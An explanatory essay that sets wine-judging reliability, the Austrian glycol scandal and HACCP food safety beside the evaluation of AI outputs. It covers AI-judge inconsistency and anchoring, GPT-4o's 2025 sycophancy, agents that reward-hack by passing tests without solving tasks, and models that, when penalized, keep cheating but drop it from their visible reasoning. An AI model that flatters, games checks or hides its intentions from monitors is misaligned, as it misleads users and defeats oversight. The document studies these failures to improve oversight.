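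Calibrating a panel requires a known reference. A laboratory can dissolve 4 grams of fructose in a liter of water and know how strong the solution is before anyone tastes it. Quality has no such reference, which is why sensory panels score named attributes and wine competitions can't simply copy their methods.

### Choosing and weighting wine judges

Competition organizers who want an overall verdict can try to identify their best judges. In *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, Cao and Stokes (2010) analyzed a US competition and separated each judge's bias, ability to discriminate and random variation. This is useful because each fault has a different remedy, as with trained assessors.

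Accreditation would go further and admit only judges who pass a test. In 2014, Hodgson and Cao applied a consistency test to results from a major competition. Few judges passed, and many of those who failed had long experience in the wine industry. Passing might not predict a judge's consistency the following year, because Hodgson had earlier found no correlation between a judge's consistency in one year and the next.

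Instead of excluding weak judges, a statistician can give their scores less weight. Carayol and Jackson (2021), in *Finding the Wise and the Wisdom in a Crowd*, suppose that judge *j*'s score for wine *i* is

$$g_{ij} = q_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where *q* is the wine's quality, *b* is the judge's general leniency or strictness, and *ε* is an error whose typical size differs between judges. If every judge scores every wine, the first step is to average the scores for each wine. A judge's average distance from those averages gives an estimate of *b*, and the scatter left over gives the variance of *ε*. The second step recalculates the quality of each wine, weighting each judge by one divided by that variance.

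They tried this on the red wines from the famous 1976 Paris tasting, in which a Californian wine, Stag's Leap, beat some of the best Bordeaux. The estimated error variance was 2.78 for the restaurateur Raymond Oliver and 17.40 for the sommelier Christian Vanneque, so Oliver's scores counted about six times as much as Vanneque's. With the new weights, Château Montrose moved ahead of Stag's Leap, by 13.93 points to 13.89.

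That reversal means very little. The published variances imply a standard error of about one point for the difference between two wines' estimates, which is 25 times Montrose's lead. The weights are also uncertain because they come from only ten wines.

Carayol and Jackson tested the method on simulated scores for wines whose true quality they knew. With 10 wines and 11 judges, it ranked the wines better than a plain average in 51 percent of the simulations and worse in 40 percent. With 100 wines, it did better in 95 percent. A small tasting therefore gains almost nothing from the method, while a competition whose judges each taste a hundred wines could gain a good deal if their errors fit the model's assumptions.

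The model can't detect a bias that all the judges share, however many wines they taste. Adding a point to every wine's quality and taking a point from every judge's leniency would fit the scores equally well, so Carayol and Jackson require the judges' biases to average zero. They use "true quality" to mean the average rating that an unlimited number of people would give, so an accurate judge is one whose scores predict that average. If one judge in eleven regularly notices a real fault that the others miss, the model counts that judge as inaccurate and gives their scores less weight.

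Repeating the reweighting can make matters worse. Each round gives more influence to judges whose scores are closest to the current estimates, which moves the estimates closer to those scores. Carayol and Jackson warn that the process can end by assigning one judge an error of zero and treating that judge's scores as the truth.

### The same steps for people who rate AI answers

Most steps in building a tasting panel have some counterpart in AI rating:

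| Tasting panel | AI raters |
|---|---|
| Screening for sharp senses | Qualification tests, degrees, professional experience |
| Agreed vocabulary | Written instructions and rubrics |
| Reference samples | Example answers with scores |
| Practice with feedback | Pilot rounds, early batches that the buyer discards |
| Samples with known differences | Questions with known answers, planted fakes |
| Blind replicates | Repeated items |
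| Retraining or removal | Warnings, lower pay, dismissal |
| Repeat tasting after a dispute | Discussion, or a ruling by a senior rater |

Rubrics have become common in both training and evaluation. A rubric lists criteria, usually with a weight for each, much as a sensory ballot lists attributes. Lv and colleagues had experts choose between pairs of AI research reports and tested how well different rubrics predicted those choices. An AI judge, a model that scores other models' outputs, rated each report from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the report with the higher weighted average was the predicted choice.

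| How the reports were scored | Agreement with the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5, scoring without a rubric for the question | 60.3% |
| GPT-5, writing a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| A model trained on experts' choices, writing a rubric for each question | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance, but Lv and colleagues had already removed the reports with obvious errors or poor organization, which it might well have caught. The result fits the experience of sensory panels, where panelists can use a list of standard faults to identify bad samples but not to rank good ones. Asking GPT-5 to write a rubric for each question made almost no difference. The clear gain came from training on thousands of expert choices, so the best rubrics reflected the experts' preferences, including any biases they shared.

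Lv and colleagues also used the rubrics as the reward in training a system that writes research reports. Its score on a public benchmark was 41.8 before this training, 42.9 after training with the general rubric and 49.3 after training with the learned ones. AI judges scored the benchmark too, so some of the gain may come from writing in a way that AI judges score highly.

Adjudication can raise agreement substantially. For the SummEval benchmark, three experts and five crowd workers scored summaries of news articles on a scale of 1 to 5. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that agreement among the experts, measured by kappa, was only 0.413, lower than the crowd workers' 0.492, but rose to 0.713 after a second round.

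The experts could see one another's first scores during that second round, so their final scores, like the safety researchers' in *TASTE*, were not independent. Panelists in sensory laboratories discuss their scores during training but then taste new samples alone in booths, so agreement in the final tasting is evidence that they have learned a common scale. A developer could do the same by having raters settle their disagreements on one set of answers and then measuring their agreement on a new set rated independently.

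Blind replicates are the most obvious omission. They cost little, and every sensory panel described here used them. But Haldar and Hockenmaier found that existing benchmarks contain no data on how consistently their human raters repeat a judgment. Even agreement between raters often goes unreported. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey of 135 papers on evaluating generated text, in which 18 percent of the papers included an analysis of agreement.

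AI developers have an advantage over wine competitions because they have items with known answers. Scores on these items can show that a whole group of raters is biased, which Carayol and Jackson's model can't do. Developers can also make such items by damaging a correct program or a sound argument in one known way, much as a sensory scientist spikes a wine with quinine, and then check whether raters mark it down. But raters who learn to catch planted faults may be no better at finding kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

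One step, training on reference standards, has no real counterpart when good work is beyond the rater's own competence. A fructose solution works as a reference because the chemist can measure its strength without tasting it and the taster can perceive it directly. Neither condition holds for, say, a new research plan in a field that the rater only half understands. Someone has to decide that the example deserves 9 out of 10, and that person may be wrong. Even if the score is right, the rater may not see what makes the plan good, and may learn only that good plans are long and have a section on limitations. Finished research with known results can supply references for some of this work, but not for kinds of work that nobody has yet done.

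### When the judge is an AI model

AI models now do much of the rating of AI outputs. They are cheap, and an evaluator can erase the conversation and ask the same question again, so repeat tests are much easier to run than with people.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on the same items. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its article, each model's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, the figures fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56.

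Turning off the randomness in a model's output makes it give the same answer every time, but this didn't make the judgments more accurate. On the faithfulness task, Qwen 3 was 79.4 percent accurate on average in a single ordinary run, 79.2 percent with the randomness turned off and 80.6 percent when the majority of three ordinary runs decided. The other two models showed the same pattern. A fixed answer is still only one of the answers the model could have given, while a majority vote cancels some of the noise.

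Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found an even wider gap between consistency and validity. Two small open models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers once:

| AI judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people's average score | Average excess over people's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
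| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The nine people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so human disagreement can't explain the low correlations. That figure is far higher than in other studies of AI raters, perhaps because a very weak model wrote the answers and many were plainly bad. If so, the AI judges' poor results are even more striking. Both judges are small, old models. Stronger models do much better on easy material but still do poorly on hard material, as Claude Fable 5's weak result on *TASTE* showed.

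AI judges are also sensitive to how the evaluator presents the task. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6 percent of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. The two models reached the same majority verdict on 76 percent of the questions.

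One of the two, GPT-4o-mini, favored the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan treats this as position bias, but the evidence is hard to interpret because the study also describes the order as random from trial to trial. If "first" means a particular answer and not a place on the screen, the model may have preferred those answers for their content. Systematically swapping the order of each pair, as in a balanced tasting, would show which explanation is right.

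A model had to vote an average of 11 times for its majority verdict to match its 50-vote verdict 95 percent of the time. These repeated votes are like 11 tastings by one judge, so they reduce random error but not the model's lasting biases.

Earlier scores can influence AI judges too. Systems that revise their own work often leave the previous score in the text the judge reads. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the judge also saw a note describing the text as a revision, with a previous score the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark.

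Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and the share of texts they passed fell by 22 and 14 percentage points. Closer analysis of selected models suggested that seeing a failing score mattered more than how low it was. The note also contained an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole effect. The shift was smallest for code reviews, at 0.05 points on average, perhaps because a judge can check code against definite requirements.

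Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested the judge on a company's own data, for which people had established the right labels. Showing the judge a wrong earlier label blocked 48 percent of the corrections and turned about 10 percent of correct judgments into the suggested error. Neither telling the judge to ignore the note nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the shift in scores. Olive oil tasters avoid the problem by working alone and never seeing another panel's scores. A developer can do the same for an AI judge by deleting the earlier score before asking for a new one.

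## Cases in which a pleasing result hid a fault

Experimenters who plant a fault can count the reviewers who miss it. Outside the laboratory, a hidden fault is reported only if somebody finds it, so reported cases can show that a failure happens and how it works, but not how often it happens. If three wine frauds come to light in a decade, they could be most of the frauds committed or a small fraction of them.

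Even a thorough investigation may not establish how common a hidden fault is. In 1985, chemists tested Austrian wines for diethylene glycol, a toxic industrial chemical that some producers had added. Press' *Scandal grows* (1985) reports that 70 of more than 300 samples in Lower Austria contained it. The historian Verena von Wiczlinski, in *Weinbau in Rheinhessen*, reports that a Munich laboratory found it in more than half of 400 samples from German shops. Yet *The Utilisation of a Central Wine Marketing Organisation*, by a participant in the later campaign to restore Austrian wine's reputation, states that only a very small percentage of producers were involved. All three may be right, since a few large firms could have supplied much of the cheap sweet wine on German shelves, and inspectors take more samples where they already suspect something.

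### The Austrian wine scandal

Austria and Germany grade their better wines by the ripeness of the grapes. Riper grapes earn a higher grade, or *Prädikat*, and a higher price. By the 1970s Austria was making more wine than it could sell at home, and German importers wanted sweet Prädikat wine at low prices. Some producers met the demand by adding diethylene glycol to ordinary table wine. Otto Nadrasky, who managed a winery in Wagram, confessed to having used it since 1978, about seven years before the authorities found out.

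Wiczlinski points out that producers added the chemical mainly to raise the wine's extract, which is everything dissolved in the wine that remains after the liquid has evaporated. A wine with a lot of extract usually tastes full and round, and a laboratory can measure the amount. Newspapers generally described the chemical as a sweetener, and it does taste slightly sweet, but Wiczlinski notes that people can barely taste it at a few grams per liter. Nadrasky said importers had told producers to deliver whatever they liked, as long as the papers and analyses were in order. Producers were therefore trying to satisfy the laboratory at least as much as the drinker.

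The Munich samples contained up to 7.7 grams of the chemical per liter, but a 1981 Beerenauslese (a high Prädikat grade) from the merchant Hans Sautner contained 48. A standard bottle held 36 grams, five to ten times the amount that can damage the kidneys of a 70-kilogram adult. At that strength, the chemical probably did change the taste.

Boing Boing's *40 years ago Austria wineries got caught sweetening wine with antifreeze* (2025) quotes a New York Times report that one of Sautner's glycol-spiked wines had won a gold medal at a wine fair in Ljubljana in 1984. The report also quotes a wine judge from Krems, who had wondered where some growers' wines got so much body. Adulteration did not stop the medal-winning wine from pleasing a jury, though the wine might have won without the glycol.

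Before 1985, some of the suspect wines had done badly in official tastings for years, while chemists could find hardly anything wrong with them. The tasters had noticed that something was off, but the laboratory could not confirm it because it had no test for diethylene glycol. The popular version, in which the chemical fooled every taster until scientists caught it, is therefore partly backward.

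It is harder to establish whether other adulterated wines had passed an official tasting. Austria awarded a quality seal to approved wines, and in June 1985 the German health ministry asked for the seal numbers of the adulterated ones. Austria refused, citing its laws. *Gifte in in- und ausländischen Weinen* (Schmidt, Müller and colleagues, 1985), a set of questions from opposition members of the German parliament, quotes a government message that Austria was reportedly testing samples it had kept when awarding the seal. These facts suggest, but don't prove, that some adulterated wines had a seal.

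The evidence about German wine is stronger, although it concerns a cruder fraud with liquid sugar. Between 1974 and 1978, officials in the Mosel-Saar-Ruwer region tested 13 percent more Prädikat wine than growers there had harvested, according to wein.plus' *Using glycol and sugar to combat the wine crisis*. In Rheinhessen the excess was 10 percent. One growers' association sold fifteen times the normal yield of a well-known vineyard. Adding up the quantities showed that some of the wine could not be genuine. Tasting a single glass could never have revealed this, because any given bottle might have been genuine.

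Records also provided the first clue to the glycol. In November 1984, a tax official in the Austrian town of Eisenstadt noticed that a winemaker was claiming the cost of a large quantity of antifreeze, although he owned only one small tractor. The official told his superior, but the suspicion remained vague. On December 21, a man who refused to give his name brought a small bottle to the federal laboratory in Vienna and told the staff that people were using its contents to adulterate wine. The liquid contained 22 percent diethylene glycol.

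Nobody had found the chemical for seven years, but once chemists knew what to look for, they developed a test in about five weeks. By January 28 the laboratory could detect 100 milligrams per liter, and it later lowered the detection limit to 5. In the spring, inspectors sent samples from 35 businesses, and chemists found the chemical in wine from seven of them.

Earlier controls had helped make the adulteration hard to find. During the 1970s and 1980s the Vienna laboratory learned to detect more and more forbidden additives, and adulterators responded by looking for substances it could not yet identify. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

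The low price of these supposedly high-quality wines should also have made buyers suspicious, according to the House of Austrian History's *1985*. A low price alone proves nothing, but ripe grapes are scarce, so wine made from them would normally cost more.

### Counterfeit old vintages

A counterfeit wine can be perfectly drinkable and have no fault except a false label. In 2012 the FBI raided the California home of Rudy Kurniawan, a well-known collector and dealer, and found bottles, corks, labels and recipes. His version of the 1945 Mouton Rothschild, one of the most famous wines of the century, was two parts Cos d'Estournel, one part Château Palmer and one part California cabernet. The Spectator's *The shocking truth about adulterated wine*, which takes the recipe from Rebecca Gibb's book *Vintage Crime*, says the blend sounds delicious.

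Professionals often can't identify such a fake. The wine critic Jancis Robinson writes in *Flushing out wine fraud and fakes* that wine could hardly be easier to doctor, even well enough to convince professionals. Part of the reason is that tasters have no dependable reference sample. Very few people have drunk enough genuine 1945 Mouton to know how it should taste, and old bottles age differently depending on how their owners stored them, so a taster can always attribute an unexpected flavor to storage.

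In 2008 a New York auction house offered bottles of Kurniawan's labeled as Clos Saint-Denis from the Burgundy estate Domaine Ponsot, with vintages going back to 1945. Laurent Ponsot, who ran the estate, knew that it had made no Clos Saint-Denis before the 1980s. He could identify the fakes from the dates on the labels, and tasting the wine would have given him less evidence. He flew to New York, and the auction house withdrew the bottles. A jury convicted Kurniawan of fraud in 2013.

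An invented reference in an AI answer is the same kind of fault, because only looking it up can expose it.

### Wines made for the critics

Winemakers can also learn what judges reward and supply it without deceiving anyone. The usual example is the American critic Robert Parker, whose scores out of 100 were very influential from the 1980s onward. His critics accused winemakers around the world of making riper, stronger and oakier wines to please him, and the documentary *Mondovino* (2004) brought that accusation to a wide audience.

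Winemakers had a financial reason to do so. In *The Impact of Gurus*, Ali, Lecocq and Visser (2008) estimated that Parker's scores for young Bordeaux changed prices by an average of 2.80 euros a bottle. They compared an ordinary year, when Parker published his scores before the estates set their prices, with 2003, when he published them afterward.

Some wineries also tried directly to raise their scores. *The Chemistry of a 90+ Wine* (Darlington, 2005) describes Enologix, a California company that chemically compared its clients' wines with highly rated ones and advised the clients on what to change. This is the clearest evidence that some producers worked toward the critics' preferences, though it doesn't show how many did or whether the advice worked.

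The evidence on the wines themselves is more ambiguous. Using measurements by Ontario's state liquor monopoly, which tests the wines it sells, *Splendide Mendax* (Alston, Fuller and colleagues, 2015) found that alcohol levels had risen by more than a warmer climate could explain, and concluded that producers' choices caused most of the rise. Riper grapes contain more sugar, which becomes alcohol, so alcohol levels would have risen if winemakers were chasing Parker's scores. But they would also have risen if ordinary drinkers had come to prefer riper wine and Parker shared their taste.

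Parker denied that he favored a single style, and growers had other reasons to pick later. Unripe grapes can make thin, harsh wine, so some of the change was an improvement by almost anyone's standard. A stronger test would compare wineries in a region before and after an influential critic started reviewing its wines, with similar wineries elsewhere as a control. On present evidence, some winemakers did aim for high scores, but critics were probably only one of several causes of the riper style.

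This case differs from the frauds because the taster gets an accurate impression of the wine. If anything was lost, it was variety. A judge can fairly give a rich, ripe wine 95 points, and other judges can fairly do the same for similar wines. Only someone who compared many wines across many years would notice the loss, and competitions don't ask judges to do that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

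A flattering answer from a chatbot may also look harmless on its own. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version praised users' poor ideas, and OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users quickly posted examples online. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

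OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). The update had added a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click under an answer. A thumbs-down often means that something is wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because the company changed several things at once, its accounts don't show how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward.

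Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk and were studying related problems.

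The company gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to a vague expert concern, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it shared a bias with the training. The training rewarded answers that users approved of, and the test then measured whether users liked the model. If people enjoy hearing that they are right, more flattery raises both the reward and the test result. A larger test would not have helped, because a larger sample does not remove a shared bias. The company said in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback misses later regret, as when a user enjoys praise, clicks to approve it, and days later wishes they had not acted on it.

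OpenAI's decision was easier to criticize afterward than to avoid at the time. Testers probably often find something slightly odd about a new model, and a company that delayed every release for that reason would release very little. We know about this warning because it turned out to be right. How often testers gave similar warnings about updates that caused no trouble is not public, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much weight such a warning should get.

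OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests and would consider blocking a release based on expert judgment, even when the A/B results were good. The sycophancy test is the simpler remedy. Testers can give a model a plainly bad plan and check whether the model praises it, or have two users present opposite sides of a quarrel and check whether the model tells both that they are right. The fault was present in the product all along, and testers could have detected it without access to the training.

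### Agents that appear to succeed

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can produce a more serious kind of false success. An agent cheats if it gets credit for a task without doing what the task required. For example, it may write code that passes the tests it can see but does not solve the general problem. The person who assigned the work sees a passing result and often a confident report.

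The security startup Gray Swan publishes results from its own safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent. The highest rates it reports are 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It reports 8.0 percent for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, so rates can differ widely even between models from one developer.

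These rates, which case reports can't supply, apply only to the chosen scenarios. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, shows how strongly the setting affects the result. METR found that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task as intended in about 30 percent of attempts on one set of research tasks, but in only 0.7 percent of attempts on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the likely reason was that the model could see the whole scoring method in the research tasks. The same model could therefore rank near the top or the bottom of a table of cheating rates, depending on which tasks the evaluator used.

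The definition of cheating matters as much as the choice of tasks. METR's staff had to examine records of the model's actions and judge whether it had broken the spirit of the task, and reasonable people can disagree about borderline cases. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes most of that judgment by altering the tests for programming problems so that they contradict the written description. An agent that follows the description must fail, so a pass almost always means that the agent cheated. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of one set of these impossible tasks. The wine officials in the Mosel could have used the same reasoning, because a region cannot legitimately submit more Prädikat wine than it harvested.

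Cheating makes up a larger share of an agent's apparent successes than of all its tasks, so the cheating rate is misleadingly low for someone who sees only the successes. Suppose an agent honestly completes 50 percent of its tasks, cheats on 8 percent and openly fails at the rest, and all the cheating looks like success. Then 8 of every 58 apparent successes, or about 14 percent, are false. If the tasks become harder and the agent honestly completes only 10 percent, with the same cheating rate, the false share rises to 8 of 18, or 44 percent. An agent may also cheat more often when honest work fails, which would raise the share further. Apparent success is therefore least trustworthy on the hardest tasks, where a human reviewer is also least able to check the result.

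A low rate of cheating still matters when an agent does many tasks. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent given 100 tasks has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once, if cheating is as likely on those tasks as it was in the test scenarios. It may well be less likely on everyday tasks.

### How each fault came to light

Whether judges could have found the fault in the product depended on their tools and on what they were looking for:

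| Case | Could anyone find the fault in the product? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Diethylene glycol in wine | Hardly by taste at common doses; easily by chemistry, once a test existed | A tax claim, an informant's sample, laboratory analysis |
| Table wine sold as Prädikat | Often not from a single bottle | Harvest figures, criminal investigations |
| Counterfeit old vintages | Rarely by taste; sometimes from the label | The estate's history, a police search |
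| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes, but the release checks included no test for it | Users' examples and complaints |
| Agents' cheating | Sometimes, with further tests | Records of the agent's actions, impossible tasks |

The GPT-4o case is the most encouraging for people who want to supervise AI by its outputs, because a simple test would probably have caught the fault. The counterfeit wines are the least encouraging, because authenticity depends on where a wine came from, and a fake blend can satisfy every taster. The glycol case falls in between. The glycol was in the wine all along, but it went undetected for seven years because nobody who examined the wine was looking for it.

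Agents' work can belong to either group. More thorough tests can expose a program that works only on the examples the agent saw, as they exposed the programs that misled raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But if an agent makes up a plausible result instead of running the experiment it was assigned, the number it reports may even be correct. Only a record of what the agent did, or a repetition of the experiment, would reveal the fraud.

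In two of these cases, experts noticed something before anyone could prove it. Austrian tasters marked down suspect wines that the laboratory could not fault, and OpenAI's testers disliked a model that users seemed to like. Each time, people gave more weight to a measurement that could not detect the fault than to experts who may have been reacting to it. This is a reason to investigate such judgments but not to obey them, because Hodgson's wine judges also disliked many wines they had liked an hour earlier. An organization could test how reliable its experts' unease is by recording every vague objection before a release and checking some months later which ones pointed to a real fault.

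## Letting judges see the process, or checking by other means

Harvest figures exposed false Prädikat wine that tasters could not have caught by judging individual glasses. Similarly, food manufacturers now routinely keep dangerous bacteria out of food mainly by controlling the steps of production, and much less by testing the finished product.

### From testing food to controlling production

In the early 1960s, NASA and the food company Pillsbury made food for the Gemini space flights, tested the finished batches, and destroyed those with irregularities. The limits on bacteria were so strict that little of the food passed, according to *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*. For the Apollo flights, NASA told its contractors to look for every point at which a critical system could fail, and it counted food as a critical system. Paul Lachance of NASA and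 Howard Bauman, a microbiologist at Pillsbury, therefore looked for where hazards could enter production, worked out how to control them, and took frequent measurements at each point. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* describes how their method became Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), on which regulators in the United States and much of Europe now base their rules.

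Simple arithmetic shows why testing the product was not enough. If a share *p* of the units in a batch is contaminated, the chance that *n* randomly chosen units are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one contaminated unit is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

In *Relevance of microbial finished product testing in food safety management*, Zwietering, Jacxsens and colleagues (2016) apply this formula to a batch of 100,000 chocolate bars, 1,000 of which contain *Salmonella*. An inspector who tests 60 bars has a 45 percent chance of finding a contaminated one, so more than half of such batches would pass.

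If one unit in 1,000 is contaminated, 60 tests will reveal it about 6 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, the inspector needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

or 2,995 units after rounding up. This number hardly depends on the size of the batch, and the manufacturer can't sell the units it tests. Even if all 2,995 are clean, a batch of 100,000 could still contain dozens of contaminated ones.

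The calculation also assumes a perfect test. If the test detects only 40 percent of contaminated units, the inspector needs to test about 7,500 units. Programmers found and fixed roughly 40 percent of the silent faults in the coding-agent experiment, so a developer looking for a one-in-1,000 fault of that kind would need people to review about 7,500 programs. Faults may also cluster in one hour's production or in one kind of question, and a sample taken elsewhere will miss them.

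Under HACCP, a critical control point is a step at which the producer must remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level for the food to be safe. NACMCF's *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), written by a committee that advises the US government, divides the method into seven principles. The producer lists the hazards, identifies the critical control points, sets a limit for each, monitors it, decides what to do when a reading breaks the limit, verifies that the system works, and keeps records.

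For milk, one such point is pasteurization, where a common limit is 72°C for 15 seconds. A thermometer in the pipe monitors all the milk that flows past it, whereas a laboratory tests a few bottles and reports later. NACMCF considers bacterial tests too slow for monitoring most control points, but useful for verifying that the whole system works. It is hard to measure how much illness HACCP has prevented, because health authorities became better at detecting outbreaks during the same years.

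A thermometer can replace a bacterial test only because microbiologists know how much heat kills the bacteria. The list of hazards must also be complete, and NACMCF warns that a plan that omits one will fail however well the staff follow it. And HACCP is designed for producers who want their food to be safe. A winery that added antifreeze on purpose would not have listed it as a hazard. All of these conditions are harder to meet when the producer is an AI model.

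### Rewarding the steps of an answer

Process supervision means checking or rewarding the steps a model takes to reach an answer, not only the answer. Suppose a model has to count the pencils in 3 boxes of 12, plus 4 loose ones. It writes 3 × 12 = 38, then 38 + 4 = 40. The answer is right because the second mistake cancels the first. Training on outcomes would reward this solution in full, but a rater who marked the steps would reject the first step.

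*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school mathematics. Both led to about the same number of wrong final answers, and rewarding outcomes required less labeling. But correct reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. The best system in the study reduced the share of right answers that rested on faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0 percent to 3.4 percent.

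A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which people labeled about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems. They used these labels to train a reward model to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and scored each solution by multiplying those chances. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25. The solution this model scored highest out of 1,860 for each problem was correct 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a reward model trained on final answers.

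Despite these results, process supervision did not become the standard way to train models on mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a strong reasoning model whose training relied heavily on whether its final answers were correct, and lists process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. The company found it hard to define a step outside simple problems and to judge whether a step was right, and the model learned to exploit the reward model's errors. With process supervision, raters don't have to judge a long solution all at once, but they still have to understand each step, which most adults can do in the pencil example and very few can do in a research-level proof.

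A developer can also read a model's steps without rewarding them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a second AI model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's written reasoning than when it saw only the actions. They then penalized the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, it still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating. Austrian adulterators had responded to better laboratory tests in much the same way. A developer who wants the written reasoning to remain informative therefore has a reason not to train on it.

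### When the written reasoning is incomplete

Even without such training, written reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended that developers monitor written reasoning, but warned that monitoring misses some misbehavior and might not remain possible.

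More recent evidence supports the warning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

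One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models.

This result makes a clean written record weaker evidence than it used to be, because the model could have done 40 minutes' worth of thinking that the record does not contain. The result doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, since a student who can do a sum mentally leaves no working either. Longer projects probably still require a lot of writing. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, but had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of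 words. How often models leave content out without being told to is unknown.

Models will probably become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable, and OpenAI expects this too. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

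### Checkpoints and fixed code

A dairy measures the temperature of its milk with a thermometer instead of asking staff how hot it was. AI developers can likewise remove some steps from the model's control, or measure them independently of the model's account. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this approach in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, using AI systems that carry out whole social science studies, from the research question to the draft paper.

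Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two arrangements, 100 times each. In one, the model worked alone from start to finish and wrote its own code to prepare and analyze the data. In the other, fixed code did the data work, and a researcher had to approve the question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally the decision to publish. Three experts judged the results and found at least one critical failure in 72 percent of the unsupervised runs and 16 percent of the supervised runs. Invented references and other fabrications were the main failure in 21 unsupervised runs but only 3 supervised runs.

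A further 80 runs separated the effects of the checkpoints and the fixed code:

| | Human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for the data work | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Code written by the model | 45% failed | 70% failed |

These figures are rough because each cell had only 20 runs. The evidence is stronger for the fixed code than for the checkpoints. Averaged over the other factor, fixed code cut failures from 58 to 28 percent, and checkpoints cut them from 53 to 33 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for checkpoints about one time in ten.

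Zhu and colleagues also counted failures in a way that favors the checkpoints. They recorded a success when a researcher stopped a flawed project, since the checkpoints were meant to keep bad work from going forward. By that measure, a checkpoint that stopped every project would have a perfect record. The method for establishing cause and effect was credible in only 65 percent of the supervised runs, so the system was better at stopping bad studies than at producing good ones. Still, that was about twice the 31 percent of the unsupervised runs.

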